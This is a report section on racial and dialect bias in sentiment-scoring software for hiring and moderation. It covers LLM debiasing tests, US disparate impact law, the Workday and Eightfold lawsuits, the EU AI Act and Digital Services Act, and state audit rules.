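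Instructing a model not to discriminate can increase its bias. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) describes tests of Gemma and LLaMA on university admissions and hiring, in which the models favoured white and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones. In the admissions tests, a simple request not to discriminate increased the bias by 45%, and a warning that discrimination is illegal and unethical increased it by 70%. In the hiring tests, both more than doubled it. Other wordings made the models reject every applicant in the hiring tests, which removed the difference between groups but would be of little use to an employer.

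Naming race may make the model give it more weight. That would fit Kondapally and colleagues' finding that telling models a text's dialect widened the gap, but neither study establishes the cause.

An instruction that works in a test can also fail in use. Karvonen and Marks note that earlier studies found simple anti-bias prompts sufficient, but in their own tests the same kind of prompt stopped working when they added realistic details to the hiring task. An employer therefore has to test the instruction on its own job advertisements and applications.

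### Changing what the score decides

How much harm a biased score does depends on how it is used. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a classifier that scores all comments containing "gay" too high. If a site deletes high-scoring comments, discussing gay life there becomes difficult. If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, these comments appear sooner than others. If the site instead publishes all the comments together after review, the bias may not affect the writers at all.

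An organisation can also stop scoring individuals and use sentiment only to follow trends. As with Aware's reports on groups of staff, this protects individuals but does not make comparisons between groups reliable. Ungless and colleagues similarly warn researchers that if one group mentions its identity more often, part of an apparent difference in mood may come from the identity terms.

Trends within one group are less affected by bias. Suppose a tool scores a team's messages 0.03 too low, and the team's average falls from 0.20 in March to 0.12 in April. The error affects both months equally, so the drop of 0.08 is still correct. The trend becomes unreliable when the mix of writers changes. If a tool scores one dialect 0.10 too low, and that dialect's share of the messages rises from 20% to 60%, the average falls by 0.04 even if nobody's mood has changed.

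Not using sentiment scores avoids every error described here, including errors that affect groups no developer has listed. What an organization loses by this depends on how useful the scores were. HireVue dropped facial analysis and lost almost no predictive power, and an employer with 50 letters can read them. Moderators of a large forum cannot read every post, so removing its filter would expose the same groups to more abuse.

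A middle course is to keep the tool but exempt the people for whom it is known to work badly, such as speakers of a language in which it performs close to chance. Human reviewers then have to assess those people, so the organisation must employ enough reviewers. Otherwise exempt job applicants wait longer than everyone else and may lose the job because of the delay.

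## What the law forbids and what has been proposed

American discrimination law has no special rule for sentiment scores. An applicant who loses a job because software misread her must rely on general laws, above all Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. A disparate impact claim usually suits her better than a claim that the employer deliberately treated her worse because of her group, since it needs no proof of intent and a score can be biased without anyone intending it.

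The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers more often than white workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without discriminatory intent, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

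### One applicant's claim

Suppose a Black applicant for a call-centre job records an answer and software scores the sentiment of the transcript. The employer uses the strict threshold from the earlier example, which 10% of white applicants and 5.7% of Black applicants pass. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of her claim:

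1. She must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The two pass rates would be a good start, if she could get them.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It might show that staff with higher sentiment scores are better at calming angry callers.
3. She can still win if the employer refuses an alternative that works equally well and has less impact, such as having a trained person rate the answers on a fixed scale.

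Two rules help her with the first step. If the sentiment score is part of a total whose parts can't be separated for analysis, the statute lets her challenge the whole process as one practice. The employer also can't defend a pass/fail filter by showing that it hired enough Black applicants in the end. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), even though the federal guidelines let enforcement agencies overlook such a filter.

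A deaf applicant can use the Americans with Disabilities Act instead. The law requires an employer to justify a test that screens out an individual because of a disability, so the applicant does not have to prove a difference in results between groups. The employer must also make reasonable accommodations, such as accurate captions.

Most applicants would never reach the first step. Employers do not mention sentiment scores in rejection emails, and applicants have only 180 days to file a charge with the EEOC, or 300 where a state agency enforces a similar law. Applicants also lack access to the employer's pass rates and the vendor's software. Even a strong claim brings little money, because Title VII allows back pay in disparate impact cases but not punitive damages or damages for distress. Few lawyers would hire a statistician for one person's back pay, so these cases make financial sense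 mainly for large groups.

### The federal retreat

On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC deleted its guidance on adverse impact from hiring algorithms and closed investigations that relied only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

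The Office of Legal Counsel's memo of June 9, 2026 reinterprets the statute itself. It would add three limits to a disparate impact claim, and each would hurt the call-centre applicant:

- The employer would have to show only that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. A plausible argument that cheerful staff please customers might be enough, without evidence that the score identifies such staff.
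- The applicant would have to give facts showing that this particular practice caused the disparity in her first court filing, before she could demand any documents.
- Her alternative would have to be as good for the employer in every respect, including cost. A trained person costs more than software, so her best alternative might be to drop the score altogether.

The memo's main argument is that fear of bad statistics pushes employers to discriminate by race. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself unlawful discrimination.

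According to the memo, even a neutral-looking measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A rejected applicant might use that reasoning against technical remedies too, such as HireVue's practice of penalising its model for score differences between groups. HireVue could reply that it is correcting measurement errors. That is a good answer if it has evidence of errors, but a weaker one if it knows only that the groups' average scores differ.

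Former EEOC leaders published a rebuttal on July 1, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They point out that Title VII has always prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, and that the memo relies on an opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. They also fear that the memo will encourage employers to use screening software without checking it against the requirements of the job. Their argument about the text is stronger, since Congress wrote the employer's burden of proof into the statute in 1991. The constitutional question is less settled, because the Supreme Court did not decide it in *Ricci*.

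One of those leaders, the former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows, says the law applies the same test to any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" (Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*). Many uses of sentiment scores would fail that test even without a comparison of pass rates. The tone of a cover letter, for example, seems to reveal little about how well someone would do warehouse work.

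The memo keeps a narrow version of disparate impact liability, though news reports sometimes overstate its effect. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), for example, describes it as declaring such liability unconstitutional. The memo binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes, so courts can ignore it and applicants can still sue.

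Applicants have lost an agency that could investigate on their behalf, and they may soon lose data as well. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending employers' reports on the demographic make-up of their workforce. By October, it had asked the White House to review its plan to withdraw the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

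### *Mobley v. Workday*

Private lawsuits matter more now that federal agencies are no longer involved. The most important is against Workday, whose software employers use to manage applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023. He says employers that used Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only qualifications.

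Workday did not employ Mobley or decide whom to hire, so the court first had to settle whether he could sue it. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination and ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, but let him argue that it acted as the employers' agent (MLex (2024)). Workday's tools allegedly reject some candidates and recommend others, which is traditionally the employer's job. The maker of an ordinary spreadsheet is not an agent, because employers do not delegate decisions to the spreadsheet. Lin added that Workday's role was "no less significant because it allegedly happens through artificial intelligence", as quoted in Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* (2024).

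On June 22, 2026, Lin extended this reasoning to California's civil rights law. Under that law, a vendor acting as an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, even if its customer is not. The law can also protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Lin let one plaintiff pursue a claim that the software picks up indirect signs of disability, such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

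These rulings establish what the plaintiffs may try to prove, but proving it has become harder. On May 29, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over the data from its bias tests (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the data, even though Workday tells the public that it performs such tests. Beeler also found that Workday does not control its customers' applicant data, though some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. The plaintiffs did win access to reports on Workday's own workforce, of a kind that the EEOC now wants to abolish.

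The age discrimination claim has gone furthest. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed it to proceed as a collective action, and more than 15,000 people have since joined. Workday argued that federal age law does not protect applicants from disparate impact, as two appeals courts have held, according to HR Dive. Lin disagreed, and on July 6, 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal mid-case (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

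Workday asked the judge on November 10 to break up the collective and to reject classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its software scored most of the people who joined. It says applicants report rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. It also says the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

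The comparison between employers proves less than Workday suggests. Most applicants for any job are rejected or hear nothing, so a list of outcomes without rates cannot show whether a feature changed anything. But the plaintiffs have to supply those rates, and because the scores are hidden, they are in the same position as the call-centre applicant. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

Two of the disputed features in the case compare applications with a job's requirements, and the third suggests past applicants to recruiters. The case is not known to involve sentiment scoring, but a vendor whose sentiment software rejects applicants could face the same kind of claim.

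### *Kistler v. Eightfold*

On January 20, 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed a proposed class action against Eightfold, a company that ranks job applicants for large employers. They avoided having to prove discrimination by suing mainly under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which Congress passed to protect people from secret and inaccurate files.

According to the complaint, Eightfold collects data from sources such as social media profiles, and its customers include Microsoft and Chevron (Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026)). It allegedly scores each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5 (Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*) and attaches labels such as "team player" and "introvert" (Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026)). The plaintiffs argue that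 this makes the score a consumer report, like a background check.

If they are right, an employer would need an applicant's permission before getting such a score. The employer would have to give her a copy and a summary of her rights before rejecting her because of it, and send a second notice afterwards (Fisher Phillips, *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, 2026). She could then find and dispute errors, such as the word "not" missing from the interview software's record of her answer.

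In April, after the case had reached federal court, Eightfold moved to dismiss it. The company argues that it is not a consumer reporting agency because it only makes software that employers use internally to analyse information applicants provide (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). That defence is weaker if Eightfold adds data from elsewhere, so the source of the data is a central factual dispute.

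The reported allegations concern match scores and personality labels, and this case is not known to depend on sentiment scoring either. But the theory would fit an attitude score well, because the Act's definition of a consumer report covers information on a person's "character" and "personal characteristics", and Predictim explicitly rated babysitters' character. The plaintiffs' approach would expose hidden scores without anyone having to prove a gap between groups, but a biased score would remain legal if the employer sent the right notices.

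### Europe's ban on emotion recognition

The European Union has gone further than the United States. Since February 2, 2025, its AI Act has prohibited software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban also applies to recruitment and probation periods, according to Human Resources Director's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover (eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*).

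The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which come from a person's body or behaviour, such as facial expressions and voice patterns. It therefore excludes most sentiment analysis. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, a summary of the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, lists "AI systems inferring emotions from written text and not based on biometric data" among the examples outside the ban. The ban does not stop an employer from using software to look for anger in an applicant's cover letter.

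Some products are close to the limits of the ban. Software that infers emotion from the way someone types uses biometric data, even though typing produces text. A program that transcribes a spoken answer and scores only the words probably falls outside the ban, though its errors may depend on the speaker's accent. According to Freshfields, the ban also covers software that infers intentions, but not software that detects physical states such as tiredness or pain. A vendor might relabel "bored" as "tired" to avoid the ban. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to a Commission official cited in BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers*, so courts could interpret the ban differently.

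The distinction between bodies and text makes sense as a protection against intrusion, since people can choose their words more easily than their expressions. It makes much less sense as a protection against discrimination, because researchers have measured large group differences in text scores and an applicant cannot easily change how she writes.

### High-risk duties from December 2027

Text scoring in hiring is still subject to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. These rules cover software that filters applications, evaluates candidates, monitors employees or helps decide on promotion and dismissal. A vendor will have to examine its training data for bias, document the product's accuracy, keep logs and design the product so that people can oversee it. An employer will have to tell applicants that it uses the system and assign trained staff to oversee it. A rejected applicant will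 be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

Under these duties, the call-centre applicant would know that a score existed, which would remove her worst obstacle. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027. Until then she can fall back on the EU's data protection law, which restricts important decisions made solely by automated means. An employer can often avoid that restriction by having a person who sees the score make a real decision, but Wilson and colleagues' experiment suggests that such a person may follow the score closely.

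### State and city rules

American states and cities have passed rules of their own, which do not depend on the federal reading of Title VII.

| Place | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yearly independent bias audit, published summary, notice to applicants | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Illinois | No use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment, notice of its use | In force since January 2026 |
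| Colorado | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, impact assessments, explanation and appeal | Passed in 2024, start postponed to June 30, 2026 to allow a rewrite |
| California | Discrimination law applies to automated decisions, employers keep the data for four years | In force since October 2025 |

California's rules fit sentiment scoring best. Their examples of automated decision systems include software that analyses facial expression, word choice or voice in online interviews, so they cover text that the European ban leaves out. The requirement to keep records for four years also preserves evidence that an applicant would need. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require many California businesses to explain such systems to applicants and, with exceptions, let them opt out.

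Illinois prohibits discriminatory effects even when the employer did not intend them, which gives applicants a state version of the claim that the federal government has abandoned. An older Illinois law requires employers to get consent before AI analyses a video interview and to explain how the analysis works.

Colorado's 2024 law was the most ambitious, but legislators delayed it because they wanted to change it, so the original text may not describe employers' current duties there. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

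New York City provides the best evidence of whether employers comply, and it is discouraging. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers without these documents may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own tool does, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that hasn't posted the documents is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

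Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but enforcement depends on detecting violations. In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible problems.

An audit that follows New York's rules can still miss the harm. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, then divides it by the highest group's share. In the earlier example, with groups of equal size and a gap of 0.03, 56% of group A and 44% of group B score above the median, a ratio of 0.79. The published figure would look borderline, but if the employer sets a cutoff that only 10% of group A passes, group B's acceptance rate is 0.57 times group A's.

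The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it cannot detect bias against deaf or older applicants. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which will often exclude Indigenous applicants. The law does not require any particular ratio, so an employer can publish a terrible result and keep using the tool, though publishing it would help an applicant who sued.

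### Rights to an explanation and an appeal in moderation

None of these employment rules helps someone whose post disappears. In the EU, the Digital Services Act does, and it has applied to nearly all online platforms since February 2024. Suppose a site in the EU removes a drag queen's affectionate insult because of a toxicity score:

1. The site must tell her what it did and which rule it applied. It must also disclose whether software detected the post or made the decision. The same duty applies if the site merely shows the post to fewer people.
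2. She has at least six months to complain to the site free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the answer, and the site may not leave it to software alone.
3. If she still disagrees, she can go to an independent dispute body, whose decision is not binding, or to court.

Small companies are exempt from the second step and from the dispute bodies but must still give reasons. American users have no comparable federal right.

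The Act entitles a user to the reasons for a moderation decision but not to the score the software gave her post, and her complaint covers only that post. If the software flags her friends' jokes every week, each friend has to complain separately. Platforms must publish error rates for their automated moderation, which could reveal such a pattern. The largest platforms must break down their accuracy figures by official EU language, but these languages don't include Arabic, which moderation software often misclassifies, and English dialects don't get separate figures. The largest platforms must also assess whether their services endanger fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, so a regulator could still ask them about Arabic and English dialects.

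### Proposals and objections

In its 2019 report, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, urged regulators to ban emotion recognition in all important decisions about people's lives and opportunities, because the science behind it was so weak. Unlike the European ban, this would cover insurance and policing as well as work and education.

Opponents of a ban can point to useful applications, such as software that helps people with a visual impairment follow a conversation. These are a reason to make exceptions, but they don't support scoring job applicants. It is harder to decide how far a ban should extend. If weak science justifies a ban on reading character from faces, employers who infer attitude from cover letters should have to produce better evidence than vendors have offered so far.

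Mohammad prefers to influence developers before they build anything. His *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2022) lists 50 considerations, including whether the task is worth automating, whose language the data represent, and whether developers need to judge individuals or could study groups instead. Developers who followed it would avoid many of the errors in this field, but it is voluntary, and vendors whose customers want individuals ranked have a financial reason to ignore it.

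*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposes giving independent auditors legal access to systems, with accreditation and a board to supervise them. This would address the weakness in HireVue's 2021 audit, for which the company chose both the auditor and the product to examine. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) argues that people should be able to see and challenge the scores that affect them, and that regulators should test scoring systems for bias. The *Kistler* plaintiffs are in effect asking a court to find that a 1970 law already gives people the right to see and challenge their scores.

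The usual objection to both ideas is cost. A large vendor can spread the price of an audit over hundreds of customers, but a small competitor cannot, so strict rules may leave employers with fewer vendors and applicants with the same score everywhere. This is a good argument for public funding of audits, or for shared test sets that any vendor could use. Small employers also have too few applicants for reliable statistics, but this is less serious because they can usually read the applicants' letters themselves.

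A deeper objection concerns validity, because a bias audit can make a worthless product look respectable. Software that scored applicants at random would pass any test of equal selection rates. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticises policy debates for assuming that products work and discussing only whether they are fair. Regulators could address this by requiring evidence that a score predicts job performance before they look at differences between groups. Under the federal guidelines, employers need such evidence only once a disparity appears, and the Office of Legal Counsel wants to relax even that requirement.

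Auditors may also combine many jobs in one figure, which hid adverse impact in some positions at pymetrics. New York lets some employers rely on data from other companies that use the same tool, although those companies may have different applicants and thresholds. Auditing each job with the employer's actual threshold would be more informative, but it costs more and needs enough applicants.

The Workday ruling adds a perverse incentive for companies to have their lawyers run bias tests, because they can then keep bad results secret. Law firms now advise their clients to organise testing this way. Beeler protected Workday's data partly because the company had not submitted them to a regulator. A law requiring vendors to file their tests with a public agency would make that secrecy much harder to defend.
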